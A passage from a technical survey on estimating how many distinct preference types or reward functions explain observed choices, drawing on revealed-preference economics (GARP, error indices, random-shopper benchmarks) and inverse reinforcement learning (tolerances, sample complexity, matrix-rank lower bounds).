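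They applied this to an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2014), in which a random sample of the Dutch population chose between two assets in 25 randomly generated budgets. The assets paid out in equally likely states. The 1,182 participants fell into 131 types, averaging about nine people each. The largest type had 20 members. A different measure of consistency, based on how much money a trader could extract from someone by exploiting their cycles, gave 101 types. Men's preferences varied more than women's. Sex, education and income did little to explain whether two people were revealed different.

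Castillo and Freer then treated all 29,550 choices as if each came from a separate person, as Crawford and Pendakur's method would. Those choices fell into only 11 types. The count is smaller because this approach groups single choices instead of people, so an inconsistent participant's choices can be split among several types. Almost 40% of the participants had an efficiency index below 0.9, and Castillo and Freer infer that some of the 11 types must contain budgets on which no choices could violate GARP.

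The figure of 131 may be too high. Adding choices to a record can raise the measured distance but never lower it, so combining two records tends to raise it even if both came from the same imperfectly consistent person. The margin $\varepsilon$ is meant to absorb this effect. Castillo and Freer prove that a large enough margin prevents false differences, and that $\varepsilon=0$ is safe if each record already shows the full extent of the person's inconsistency. Twenty-five choices may be too few to show it, in which case some of the 131 types reflect short records rather than different preferences.

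Castillo and Freer find that stricter assumptions about preferences significantly reduce their estimated number of types when the data do not support those assumptions. By contrast, narrowing the class of rewards can only raise $K_{\min}$ or make it undefined. Their estimate falls because a stricter standard makes each person look less rational on their own, so combining two people makes less difference. A small estimate could therefore mean that people are alike or that the model describes all of them badly.

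### Compatible in pairs, separate in a population

Several minimal partitions may exist, so whether two people share a type can depend on which one the algorithm happens to find. *A Non-Parametric Approach to Heterogeneity Analysis* (Seror, 2025) therefore repeats the partition many times. Each round draws a subset of every person's choices and divides the people into groups whose drawn choices a single utility function can rationalise. The share of rounds in which two people land in the same group is their co-typing frequency. These frequencies form a network, in which two people rarely grouped together may still be linked through someone often grouped with each of them.

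In the example of the five cyclists, if the algorithm found each of the five minimal divisions equally often, every neighbouring pair would have a co-typing frequency of 0.4 and every other pair a frequency of 0. Cyclists 1 and 3 conflict, but they would still be linked through cyclist 2.

Testing people only in pairs can make them look more alike than partitioning them into types does. Five of the cyclists' ten pairs are compatible, but any minimal partition puts only two pairs together. The mean co-typing frequency is therefore 0.2, which is 0.3 below the share of compatible pairs.

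Pairwise conflicts alone can produce such a gap, as they do for the five cyclists, who have no conflict sets larger than two. Conflicts among three or more people, like the one among the milk buyers, would also produce a gap, but a gap alone doesn't show that they exist.

Even rare pairwise conflicts can divide a large population. Suppose 480 households form 80 blocks of six, and each household conflicts with everyone in its own block and nobody else. Each household then conflicts with only 5 of the other 479, so about 99% of pairs are compatible. But a type can contain at most one household from each block, so a household shares its type with at most 79 others. The mean co-typing frequency is therefore at most 0.165, which is over 0.8 below the share of compatible pairs, even though every conflict is between two households. An analyst would have to compare the number of types with the chromatic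 number of the pairwise graph to find out whether larger conflict sets matter.

The co-typing frequency also depends on the sizes of the types. In a large population, if type $i$ contains a share $s_i$ of the people, the chance that two people drawn at random share a type is about $\sum_i s_i^2$. Three equal types give 0.33. One type with 55% of the people gives the same total if it contributes about 0.30 and many tiny types together add about 0.03. An analyst therefore cannot infer the number of types from a mean of 0.33. The frequency also depends on how many choices are drawn in each round, because drawing fewer choices can remove conflicts but not create them.

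### How different two people are

The methods described so far only separate people who could share a utility function from those who could not. Surana instead measures how much their preferences differ, using the Kemeny distance. For two strict rankings of the same bundles, this distance is the number of pairs of bundles that the rankings order differently. Dividing by the total number of pairs gives a value between 0 and 1.

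Since purchases reveal only part of a person's ranking, Surana calculates bounds on the distance between two people's rankings. For each bundle that a person did not buy, the method considers hypothetical prices at which buying it would not contradict the person's actual purchases. The test for contradictions is a stricter version of GARP that rules out indifference between different bundles. Different hypothetical prices give different admissible rankings. The lower bound is the distance between the two people's most similar admissible rankings, and the upper bound is the distance between their least similar ones.

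Suppose one person's purchases show that they rank bundle $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, while another's show only that they rank $y$ above $x$. The second person's full ranking could be $y,x,z$, which disagrees with the first person's on one of the three pairs, or $z,y,x$, which disagrees on all three, so the normalised distance is between $1/3$ and 1. Testing whether the two could share a utility function would show only that they could not.

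The upper bound shows differences in preferences that the minimum number of types can miss. Two people who could share a utility function may still have very different preferences, because the data may be too limited to reveal a conflict. Surana argues that, for this reason, measures of how far two people's choices are from joint consistency, such as the efficiency index, tend to understate differences in preferences. These measures also depend on prices and incomes, so people with similar budgets can look alike even when their tastes differ.

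Using data on American households from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, Surana grouped people whose bounds indicated similar preferences. These groups gave more accurate out-of-sample predictions of demand and more informative welfare analyses than groups based on observed attributes. This suggests the groups are useful for prediction, but their number does not estimate $K_{\min}$, because members of a group need only have similar preferences, while members of a type must be able to share a utility function exactly. The distance also compares only two people at a time, so on its own it cannot reveal a conflict like the one among the three milk buyers.

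### From purchases to trajectories

Crawford and Pendakur point out that their approach extends to any model of choice with a revealed-preference test. For trajectories, the linear programme for finding a common reward can replace GARP, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

The measure of Cherchye and colleagues can also be applied to demonstrations. If a delivery log records each courier's depot and vehicle, the analyst can count the rewards needed within each depot and within each vehicle type, and see which split gives the lower total. Repeated subsampling requires only that each courier have several trajectories.

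Surana's distance can also compare rewards. Take three outcomes from the courier example: the park route, the bridge route before the roadworks, and the bridge route during them. Every courier prefers the bridge before the roadworks to the bridge during them, because the roadworks add steps and traffic. Couriers can therefore disagree only about how the park compares with each of the two bridge outcomes. Suppose one courier strictly prefers the bridge before the roadworks to the park, which means $w$ is below about 0.56, and another strictly prefers the park, which means $w$ is above about 0.56. They also disagree about the park and the bridge during the roadworks if the first courier's $w$ is below about 0.05. The normalised distance between them is therefore between $1/2$ and 1.

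GARP itself is less useful for counting rewards, because it allows curved utility functions while returns are linear in feature expectations. If demonstrators want more of every feature, counting types with GARP gives a valid lower bound on the number of linear rewards, but the bound may be well below the true minimum. If a feature may be good for one demonstrator and bad for another, as climbing is for cyclists, the analyst cannot assume that utility is increasing. Then the fact that an option costs less than the chosen one no longer shows that the demonstrator strictly prefers the chosen one.

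Cosaert's graph gives the exact number of rewards only when pairwise tests are enough to show which demonstrations can share a reward, as they are for couriers whose only unknown weight is their dislike of traffic.

Ties matter more for trajectories than for purchases. Under Cosaert's condition, as Cherchye and colleagues state it, two people conflict if they had the same budget and bought different bundles. Both purchases are consistent with GARP, because the two bundles can have the same value under one utility function. This difference seldom changes the count in a household survey, since few households have exactly the same prices and spending. But demonstrators who start from the same place in the same environment face the same options, so the count depends heavily on whether the analyst allows ties, as with the three taxi drivers. Because prices differ, economists can obtain a count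 such as four or five without deciding whether to allow ties. A log of trajectories can provide similar variation if the demonstrators had different starting points, destinations or road conditions.

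## Errors that raise the count and thin data that lower it

A commuter parks in one of ten bays every working day and prefers bay 1. On 2% of days the commuter is distracted and parks in one of the other nine at random. One strict ranking explains about 98% of these choices. But a ranking puts only one bay first, so explaining every choice requires a separate ranking for each bay that appears in the record. The number of rankings required averages about nine over 1,000 days and reaches ten in a long enough record, so more data makes this count a worse guide to how many preferences the commuter has.

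Thin data lowers the count. If no bay was free on more than one day, a single ranking would explain the choices of even a commuter who parks at random.

### Leaving some choices unexplained

One way to allow for slips is to find the most choices that a single preference can explain and count the rest as errors. The Houtman–Maks index, proposed in 1985, is the largest share of a person's choices that one utility function can rationalise. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an index of 0.941, meaning that the largest subset of choices satisfying GARP contains 94.1% of them. The commuter's index is about 0.98. For the shopper in the opening section, whose two purchases contradict each other, it is 0.5. The index works for the commuter, but if the data pooled two groups with different preferences, it would count the smaller group's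 choices as errors.

Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, puts a price on both kinds of explanation. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the smallest number of choices that $k$ preferences must leave unexplained. Her method picks the $k$ that solves

$$\min_k\; k+\lambda\,\varepsilon_k.$$

An extra preference is justified only if it explains at least $1/\lambda$ more choices. If $\lambda$ is above 1, an unexplained choice is penalized more than an extra preference, so preferences are added until every choice is explained, as in Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler. If $\lambda$ is below $1/\varepsilon_1$, even a perfect explanation doesn't justify a second preference, and the result is the same as Houtman and Maks's. For the commuter, each extra ranking explains only two or three of the 1,000 days, so $\lambda=1/30$, for example, gives one ranking.

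Liang proves that a suitable $\lambda$ recovers the true number of preferences, $K$, from enough data. In her model, a fixed distribution generates the menu and the preference behind each choice, and the analyst does not see which of the $K$ preferences applies. The person picks the best option under that preference with probability at least $1-p$, and the errors can follow any pattern.

The evidence for $K$ preferences comes from what Liang calls a $K$-violation. This is a set of $K$ choices in which the chosen options are all different and each of them was available every time. Three commuters who all found bays 1, 2 and 3 free and parked in different ones form a 3-violation. A ranking can explain only one of the three choices, so they need three rankings. Let $\delta$ be the number of non-overlapping $K$-violations that error-free choices would contain, as a share of all choices, in a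 large sample. Choose a ceiling $\bar p$ above the true error rate and set $\lambda=1/(\bar p n)$ for $n$ choices. If

$$\delta>\frac{\bar p}{(1-\bar p)^K},$$

the method returns $K$ with a probability that tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

The proof compares the number of errors and the number of $K$-violations left intact by them with $\bar pn$, the number of choices that a preference must explain to be worth adding. In a large sample there are fewer than $\bar pn$ errors, so no preference beyond the true $K$ can explain enough choices to be worth adding. Each $K$-violation stays intact with probability at least $(1-\bar p)^K$, so more than $\bar pn$ of them survive. With fewer than $K$ preferences, each surviving $K$-violation contains at least one unexplained choice.

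These conditions are hard to meet. Each $K$-violation uses $K$ choices, so $\delta$ cannot exceed $1/K$, and the inequality can hold for at most five preferences when $\bar p=0.1$ and at most 11 when $\bar p=0.05$. The guarantee also needs a large sample. Liang's proof bounds the probability of more than $\bar pn$ errors by $e^{-2(\bar p-p)^2n}$. With 500 choices, this bound is 0.67 when $\bar p$ is 0.02 above the true error rate $p$, and 0.08 when it is 0.05 above.

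The preferences must also differ enough. Suppose people have the rankings $abc$, $acb$ and $cba$. Every choice that one of these rankings explains is also consistent with $abc$ or $cba$, so even unlimited data without errors would reveal only two preferences. Errors can also hide a preference. If two rankings of 100 options differ only in the order of the two worst, only a choice between those two can distinguish the rankings, and an error in that choice removes the evidence that they differ. An exact count from data with errors may therefore be too high or too low.

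### The fifth type of milk buyer

Liang applied her method to the 500 milk purchases for which Crawford and Pendakur needed four or five types. She counted a bundle as available to every household that could have afforded it, and treated Crawford and Pendakur's approximate values of $\varepsilon_k$ as exact. The figures below follow from the thresholds she reports.

| Preferences | Purchases left unexplained | Explained by the last preference added | Assumed error rate at which the method stops here |
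|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 | above 0.2 |
| 2 | 79 | 100 | 0.106 to 0.2 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 | 0.036 to 0.106 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 0.016 to 0.036 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | below 0.016 |

The fifth preference explains only eight purchases, which Liang would treat as errors if households err at least 1.6% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, which is plausible for a month of grocery shopping, only three preferences remain. The milk data do not show which rate is right, so the whole table is more useful than any single row.

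The same numbers can give a lower bound that does not depend on $\lambda$. If at most $m$ choices are slips, the true preferences leave at most $m$ choices unexplained, so the true number of types is at least the smallest $k$ for which $\varepsilon_k\le m$. With at most 30 slips among the milk purchases, the bound would be three. But this bound is not guaranteed, because Crawford and Pendakur's algorithm gives upper bounds on $\varepsilon_k$, and a guarantee needs lower bounds.

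Sets of mutually conflicting demonstrations can give a lower bound that tolerates some errors. If a pool contains $D$ non-overlapping sets of $K$ mutually conflicting demonstrations, any $k<K$ rewards leave at least $D(K-k)$ demonstrations unexplained. For example, with 20 separate trios of mutually conflicting couriers, at least three rewards are needed as long as fewer than 20 demonstrations contain mistakes. An ordinary lower bound based on one trio fails if a single courier in it made a mistake.

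### Tolerances for long trajectories

Exempting whole demonstrations works badly when each one contains many decisions. If a demonstrator slips on 1% of steps, about 63% of 100-step trajectories contain at least one slip. Even under the most favourable conditions, Liang's theorem allows two preferences to be recovered only if the error rate is below about 0.27. When the unit is a 100-step trajectory, the demonstrator must therefore slip on fewer than about one step in 320. Yet most slips do little harm. If a courier misses a turn and takes the next one, the trip takes a minute longer, and an analyst would not want to discard it.

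Afriat's efficiency index, which Castillo and Freer used to compare people, depends on the size of the worst violation, while the Houtman–Maks index depends on how many choices must be removed to make the rest consistent. Someone who makes 99 sensible purchases and one absurd one has a Houtman–Maks index of 0.99 but may have a very low efficiency index.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the counterpart of Afriat's index is a suboptimality tolerance. Kim and colleagues assign each demonstrator $k$ a declared tolerance $\tau_k$ and keep the rewards under which that demonstrator's return falls short of the best by at most $\tau_k$. The exact test required the ceiling on returns to equal the demonstrator's return. The relaxed test allows a gap:

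$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)-\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)d_k(s,a)\le\tau_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

where $d_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and $v$ still satisfies the Bellman inequalities. All the constraints are linear in $r$ and $v$, so one linear programme can test whether a group of demonstrators in the same environment could share a reward. The covering methods then work as before, with this programme in place of the exact test.

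Kim and colleagues use the programme to narrow down a single reward, not to count rewards. They assume that every declared tolerance is large enough for the true reward. Adding a demonstrator can then never enlarge the set of joint rewards, and they give a condition under which it must shrink the set. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 50 state-action pairs and a new one spends 20% of the time on other pairs, the set shrinks whenever the new tolerance is below $0.2/50=0.004$.

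Like a margin, a tolerance is meaningful only if the reward's scale is fixed. Under Kim and colleagues' rule that rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, the average reward with 100 states and four actions is 0.0025, so a tolerance of 0.01 is four times the average reward. Nearly flat rewards can also pass under this normalisation. Occupancy measures sum to 1, so every policy's return lies between the smallest and largest entries of $r$. If these entries differ by at most $\tau$, the reward rationalises every demonstration within the tolerance. Such a reward need not be trivial, so a count that excludes only trivial rewards will still be 1.

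To avoid this, one can measure the shortfall relative to what the demonstrator could have gained over a reference policy that sometimes takes every action, such as choosing at random. Write $J^*$, $J_k$ and $J_0$ for the returns of the best policy, the demonstrator and the reference policy. The condition $J^*-J_k\le\tau(J^*-J_0)$ is the same as

$$(1-\tau)J^*\le J_k-\tau J_0.$$

This condition no longer depends on the reward's scale, and it becomes linear when the upper bound from the Bellman inequalities replaces $J^*$. For any $\tau$ below 1, adding the requirement $J_k-J_0\ge1$ removes the trivial rewards and no others. Under this definition, the three taxi drivers need two rewards at every tolerance below 1, because the occupancy measure of random driving is an average of theirs and so no single reward can make all three better than random driving.

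### Why one tolerance is not enough

Raising the tolerance enlarges every demonstrator's feasible set, so $K_{\min}$ stays the same or falls. In the five-cyclist example, suppose all weight vectors and comparison vectors have length 1, and each cyclist accepts any ride that scores at most $\tau$ below the best alternative. Each comparison then allows an extra $\arcsin\tau$ of angle on either side. Three neighbouring cyclists can share a reward once this extra angle reaches 22°, and all five can once it reaches 58°. $K_{\min}$ is therefore 3 for tolerances below about 0.375, 2 from there to about 0.848, and 1 above that.

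Reporting only $K_{\min}=2$ at a tolerance of 0.5 would hide how much the count depends on the tolerance. The full curve $K_{\min}(\tau)$ lets readers choose a tolerance based on how careful they think the demonstrators were. If each demonstrator's shortfall under their true reward is at most $\tau$, then $K_{\min}(\tau)$ is a lower bound on the true number of rewards. If the count falls from 40 to 5 as the tolerance rises from 0 to 0.01 and then stays at 5 until 0.2, errors of at most 0.01 could account for 35 of the original 40 rewards, but it would take errors of about 0.2 to lower the count further.

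An error rate estimated in a laboratory is a poor basis for choosing the tolerance for a delivery log, because people's consistency in one setting may not predict their consistency in another. Chen and colleagues compared 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers' purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months with the same people's choices in an experiment with 22 investment decisions. Consistency scores in the two settings were uncorrelated on all four indices they used. Scores in three experimental tasks were moderately correlated with each other, while scores for different supermarket categories and periods generally had low correlations.

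If some demonstrators are known to be experts, we can also learn about the reward from a tolerance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies one optimal expert and several others whose loss, from any starting state, is at most a known amount $\xi_i$. The optimal expert's feasible rewards have the form given earlier, shaping terms minus a penalty $\zeta(s,a)$ for each action the expert never takes. Each of the other experts adds linear constraints that require the expected discounted sum of the penalties they incur to be at most $\xi_i$.

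Suppose the taxi driver who waits at the airport is the optimal expert and the driver who shuttles back and forth is the suboptimal one. Starting from the airport, the second driver incurs the penalty $\zeta_{AD}$ every other hour, for a total of $\zeta_{AD}/(1-0.81)$. If shuttling loses at most 1, then $\zeta_{AD}\le0.19$. This rules out the simplest explanation of the first driver's behaviour, a reward of 1 per hour of waiting at the airport, because shuttling would then lose 10. The second driver never stays in town, so the penalty for staying there has no limit. Poiani and colleagues conclude more generally that a suboptimal expert narrows the set of rewards most when it behaves differently from the optimal one but loses little.

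A demonstrator whose declared loss is too small can therefore split a group when rewards are counted. If the drivers' employer wrongly believes that shuttling loses at most 1, an analyst who relies on that figure will reject the correct reward for the pair and may add one that neither driver has. A tolerance that is too large can hide a real difference but cannot create a false one, so a lower bound should use the larger of two plausible values.

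### Policies and transitions estimated from samples

A tolerance allows for the demonstrators' errors, but the analyst also introduces errors by estimating policies and transition probabilities from a finite log. Errors in the estimated policy are often harmless, because the feasible set depends only on which actions a demonstrator takes, not on how often. But the log can miss a rare action entirely. If a demonstrator takes an action on 1% of visits to a state, the probability that it never appears in 100 visits is 0.37. Missing that action removes a constraint, which enlarges the feasible set and can lower the count but not raise it.

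Errors about transitions can move the feasible set in either direction, and it takes a lot of data to make them small. Metelli and colleagues proved the first lower bound on the number of samples needed to estimate a feasible reward set in the worst case. Their algorithm may query any state and action, sees where the action leads, and must return a set in which every reward is within $\eta$ of a truly feasible one, and vice versa, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and tasks of $H$ steps whose transition probabilities stay the same at every step, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

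$$\frac{H^2SA}{\eta^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big).$$

If the probabilities change from step to step, $H^2$ becomes $H^3$. Sampling every state-action pair equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. With the theorem's constants, a problem with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps can require about 680,000 samples for $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=1/32$. This assumes that the expert's policy is known and that the analyst may experiment freely. An analyst who has only a log of trajectories can't choose what to sample, and some state-action pairs may never appear in the log.

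Suboptimal experts can further increase the amount of data needed. Poiani and colleagues derive a similar bound for discounted problems, with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in place of $H^2$. They prove a second bound for experts whose losses are small enough, and it grows as those experts take some of their actions more rarely. Experts with small losses also reveal the most about the reward.

The bounds apply to the whole feasible set, but a count may need much less. To show that two demonstrators need different rewards, an analyst only has to establish that their feasible sets do not overlap. Rough estimates are enough if the sets are far apart, but if they almost touch, as in many of the examples with ties, no realistic sample will show whether they overlap.

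Treating estimated transition probabilities as exact does not guarantee a correct result. Metelli and colleagues construct a case in which an expert's action must beat the alternatives by a fixed margin. Some reward meets this requirement under the true transition probabilities, but if the task is long enough, an arbitrarily small change in those probabilities leaves no reward that does. An analyst using the changed probabilities would wrongly conclude that the demonstrator wasn't following any reward in the class.

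A finite-sample count remains a valid lower bound if every demonstrator's estimated set contains the true one, because any group that fails the test with these larger sets would also fail with the true ones. The outer sets that Lazzati and colleagues construct have this property with high probability. It must hold for all demonstrators at once, so with 200 demonstrators and an overall failure probability of 5%, each estimated set may miss part of the true one with probability at most 0.00025.

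The cost is easy to calculate when the environment is known and only the demonstrators' feature expectations come from data. Suppose there are $n$ demonstrators with $m$ independent trajectories each, and $d$ features whose discounted sums lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, every estimated feature expectation is within

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2nd/\delta)}{2m}}$$

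of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the absolute values of the reward weights sum to at most 1, adding $t$ to the tolerance preserves the lower bound. For 200 demonstrators, three features and $\delta=0.05$, the addition is about 0.32 with 50 trajectories per demonstrator and 0.03 with 5,000. On a scale where returns differ by at most 1, an addition of 0.32 can hide many real differences.

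### Random shoppers

When every allowance for error lowers the count, the analyst needs to know whether a low count is informative. Economists faced this problem with GARP, which consumers often pass because almost any choices from their budgets would pass. In 1987, Bronars proposed simulating shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets. The share of these shoppers who violate GARP is the test's power against random behaviour.

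In the opening section's example, a shopper spent 3 at prices $(3,2)$ and then 3 at prices $(2,3)$. If the shopper instead divided the money at random, with every split between the goods equally likely, the purchases would violate GARP only if less than 40% went to the cheaper good in each period. The probability of that is $0.4^2=0.16$, so random behaviour passes 84% of the time.

Selten's measure of predictive success, which Beatty and Crawford applied to consumer data in 2011, subtracts this pass rate for random behaviour from the pass rate of real people. The random pass rate is the theory's "area", the fraction of all possible choices that the theory permits. If 90% of real shoppers passed the test above, predictive success would be only 0.06.

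People are unlikely to spend uniformly at random, so the choice of benchmark matters. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) describes an alternative from Andreoni and colleagues (2013), who drew simulated choices from the observed distribution of choices. For data that pass the test, Andreoni and colleagues also proposed an index equal to the smallest change in budgets that would produce a violation, where a tiny change indicates that the test was sensitive.

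Gauthier and colleagues assume no particular model of irrational behaviour. They ask how many observations are needed to detect, with high probability, a consumer whose demand differs from every rational demand function by at least a given amount. They assume that demand changes smoothly with prices and income and that the analyst observes it at randomly drawn budgets. With enough observations, any smooth function that fits the data must be close to the consumer's true demand on average. If that demand is far from rational, no smooth rational demand function can fit the data, so the test rejects rationality. They present this result mainly as a proof that such guarantees exist, because using it requires knowing how quickly demand can change and how prices were drawn.

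### More goods, less content

With a fixed number of observations, GARP can become easier to satisfy as the number of goods grows, even though there are more trade-offs to get right. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as goods are added, provided relative prices stay within fixed limits and keep varying between goods.

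The two-period example shows why. Suppose each good is replaced by ten varieties at the same price, and the random shopper divides spending among all 20, with every division equally likely. The probability of spending less than 40% on the ten cheaper varieties is then about 0.19, and the probability of doing so in both periods is about 0.035. With 50 varieties of each good, the probability of a violation is about one in 2,000. Random spending over many goods is almost always nearly even, while violations require lopsided spending. Crawford and Tian show that the same is true of longer cycles, because every cycle includes at least one comparison in which the other bundle would be unaffordable if spending were even.

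Their simulations show that this happens with realistic numbers of goods. They matched the variation in prices to scanner data from 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten observations, random choices passed GARP more than 90% of the time once there were nine goods, and more than 95% once there were 11. With 20 observations, reaching those rates took 13 and 15 goods. Even with 50 observations, the pass rate reached 95% by 20 goods. The test is more demanding when prices vary less, because budget lines cross more often. With 25 observations, halving the spread of log prices raised the number of goods needed for a 90% pass rate from 14 to 42.

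Restricting the form of preferences restores some of the test's power to reject random choices. With 24 goods and ten observations, random choices pass GARP 99.96% of the time. If utility must be a sum of separate utilities for three groups of eight goods, they pass 66% of the time, and with six groups of four, they pass 0.5% of the time. The gain depends on whether the groups are right, just as the gain from restricting a reward to certain features depends on whether the analyst chose the right features.

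A sequence of budgets designed to expose contradictions can also make them harder to detect. In one such design, each new budget makes the previous bundle exactly affordable. With ten goods and the same price variation, random choices passed the test 97% of the time under this design, compared with 77% when budgets were drawn independently. Crawford and Tian explain that one extreme set of relative prices can push the next budget so far out or in that few budgets cross.

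These pass rates apply to a single consumer's data and not directly to the number of types in a population, because pooling many households also increases the number of observations. To check a count in the same way, one can generate random purchases on the same budgets and count the types they need. If random purchases by 500 households also needed only five types, Crawford and Pendakur's result would not be evidence about Danish tastes.

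### Random drivers

The same benchmark works for demonstrations. One keeps the real pool's environments, starting points, features, restrictions and tolerance, replaces each demonstrator's policy with a random one, and computes $K_{\min}$. Repeating this many times gives a distribution to compare with the real count. If computing $K_{\min}$ exactly takes too long, one should compute lower and upper bounds by the same methods for the real and simulated pools, since a greedy algorithm may overstate the two counts by different amounts.

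A simple case needs no simulation. Ten couriers in ten towns each choose between a bridge and a park. The bridges differ, so the two routes tie at a different positive value of $w$, the dislike of traffic, in each town. If all the couriers share a single $w$, those in towns with tie values above $w$ take the bridge and the others take the park. As $w$ rises, only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of choice occur. If each courier instead tosses a coin, the probability that one reward explains all ten choices is $11/1{,}024$, or about 1%. With three couriers it is $4/8$. A count of 1 is therefore strong evidence of a common $w$ when there are ten couriers, but almost no evidence when there are only three.

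Finding that one reward fits is weaker evidence when there are more features, just as passing GARP is weaker evidence when there are more goods. Suppose each of 20 demonstrators makes a single choice between two options, and the weights may have either sign. The formula for the number of regions in the space of weights also gives the number of choice patterns that one reward can explain. If the comparison vectors are in general position and each choice is made by a fair coin toss, the probability that one reward can explain all 20 choices is 0.0004 with three features, exactly one half with ten, and 1 with 20. If an analyst adds features until one reward fits, the fit may therefore reflect only the number of features.

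The benchmark needs more care when demonstrations are longer. In a restricted class, a randomly drawn policy is often optimal for no reward, which leaves $K_{\min}$ undefined. One can report how often this happens, as Bronars would, and compare counts at a tolerance that most of the random policies meet. Another option is to draw a separate random reward for each simulated demonstrator and use its optimal policy. This shows how large $K_{\min}$ would be if every demonstrator had a different reward. If 200 such demonstrators usually need only six rewards, a count of six in the real data is no evidence that the population has six groups, or even that its members have anything in common. A third option, in the spirit of Andreoni and colleagues, is to shuffle the observed routes among demonstrators who faced the same choices.

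It also helps to simulate demonstrators who share one reward and occasionally slip, to see how far errors alone raise the count. If the ten couriers have the same $w$, in the middle of the ten tie values, and each takes the wrong route with probability 0.05, one reward still explains all ten choices with probability 0.67. This is because a slip by a courier whose tie value is close to $w$ can look like a slightly different $w$. Otherwise the count is 2, the most that any pattern of their choices can require. A count of 1 is about 60 times as likely from these couriers as from ten who toss coins. A count of 2 is about three times as likely from the coin-tossers, so it is much weaker evidence about which kind of courier produced the log.

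## Lower bounds from the frequencies of repeated choices

If demonstrators choose probabilistically, as in the econometricians' models, no single action can rule out a reward. An analyst can still count types if the log contains several choices by each demonstrator, because when demonstrators differ, a person's choice on one day helps predict their choice on another.

Suppose couriers leave the same depot on two mornings, in the same conditions, and each time choose between the bridge and the park. Half of them take the bridge with probability 0.9 each morning, and the other half with probability 0.2. The log links each courier's two choices but does not record which half they belong to. The shares of couriers making each pair of choices are as follows.

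| | Bridge on day 2 | Park on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge on day 1 | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| Park on day 1 | 0.125 | 0.325 |

The first entry is the average of $0.9^2$ and $0.2^2$. On each day 55% of couriers take the bridge. If all of them did so with probability 0.55, independently each day, only $0.55^2$, or about 30%, would take it twice. The rows of the table would then be proportional and its determinant would be zero. Here the determinant is

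$$0.425\times0.325-0.125\times0.125=0.1225,$$

so there must be at least two types of courier.

### One matrix per type

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2013), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of the Number of Components in Multivariate Mixtures*, give the general argument. Call demonstrators with the same policy a policy type. Let $\alpha_m$ be the share of type $m$, and let the vectors $x_m$ and $y_m$ hold its choice probabilities on two occasions. If a person's two choices are independent given the type, the matrix of joint frequencies is

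$$P=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,x_m y_m^{\top}.$$

Every row of $x_my_m^{\top}$ is a multiple of $y_m^{\top}$, so this matrix has rank one. A sum of $M$ such matrices has rank at most $M$, so the rank of $P$ is a lower bound on the number of types.

The argument needs no other assumptions about the choice probabilities, which may differ between occasions. It also holds when people make random slips, so a commuter who occasionally parks in the wrong bay still counts as one type, however many bays appear in the record.

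The rank cannot exceed the number of options, so two choices between two routes cannot show that there are more than two types. Suppose a third group of couriers takes the bridge with probability 0.55, and the three groups are equally common. Two equally common types with probabilities of about 0.836 and 0.264 would produce the same table, so no method could detect the third group from it.

With four mornings, the analyst can use the four possible pairs of choices on the first two mornings as rows and those on the last two as columns. The resulting $4\times4$ matrix has rank 3 for these three groups. In general, counting $M$ types who choose between two actions with unchanging probabilities takes $2(M-1)$ occasions.

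The rank can also be smaller than the number of types that the frequencies require, because a mixture cannot contain negative shares or probabilities. Suppose four equally common types of courier each take a different one of four roads on Monday. On Tuesday, each type is equally likely to take either of two roads:

$$P=\frac18\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first and last rows add up to the same vector as the middle two, so the rank is 3, but no mixture of three types produces this matrix. The smallest number of types that can produce a matrix is its nonnegative rank, which is NP-hard to compute in general. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that if the number of types does not exceed the number of options on either occasion, then for randomly drawn type shares and choice probabilities, the ordinary rank equals the number of types with probability one. The two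 ranks are also equal whenever the ordinary rank is at most 2 or one occasion has at most three options.

### Choices along a path of states

In a Markov decision process, demonstrators may reach different states, and their own actions help to determine which. The analyst can compare those who passed through the same states. Among demonstrators who start in $s_1$, let $\alpha_m$ be the share of type $m$ and $\pi_m$ its policy. The probability that a demonstrator takes $a_1$, moves to $s_2$ and takes $a_2$ is

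$$\sum_m\alpha_m\,\pi_m(a_1|s_1)\,p(s_2|s_1,a_1)\,\pi_m(a_2|s_2).$$

For fixed $s_1$ and $s_2$, these probabilities form a matrix with a row for each $a_1$ and a column for each $a_2$. The transition probability multiplies each row by a constant, which does not change the rank if the constant is positive, so the analyst does not need to know the transition probabilities. The same holds for longer paths, because each transition probability depends on only one of the actions and so rescales either rows or columns.

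Selecting demonstrators by their path changes the mix of types and may leave some types out. The rank is still a valid lower bound, so the analyst can take the largest rank found on any path.

Selection fails when the next state reveals the action, as it does for the taxi driver. Every driver who is in town for two consecutive hours must have chosen to stay in the first, so that choice doesn't vary. Treating each whole trajectory as one choice works better. If each driver starts in town every morning, the rows can be Monday's routes and the columns Tuesday's.

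Longer records can identify the types' choice probabilities as well as the number of types, and *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) shows that three periods can be enough. In the paper's simple case, where all types face the same transition probabilities, the observed variables that affect choices must take at least as many values as there are types, and the types must respond to them differently enough.

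### Testing the rank in a sample

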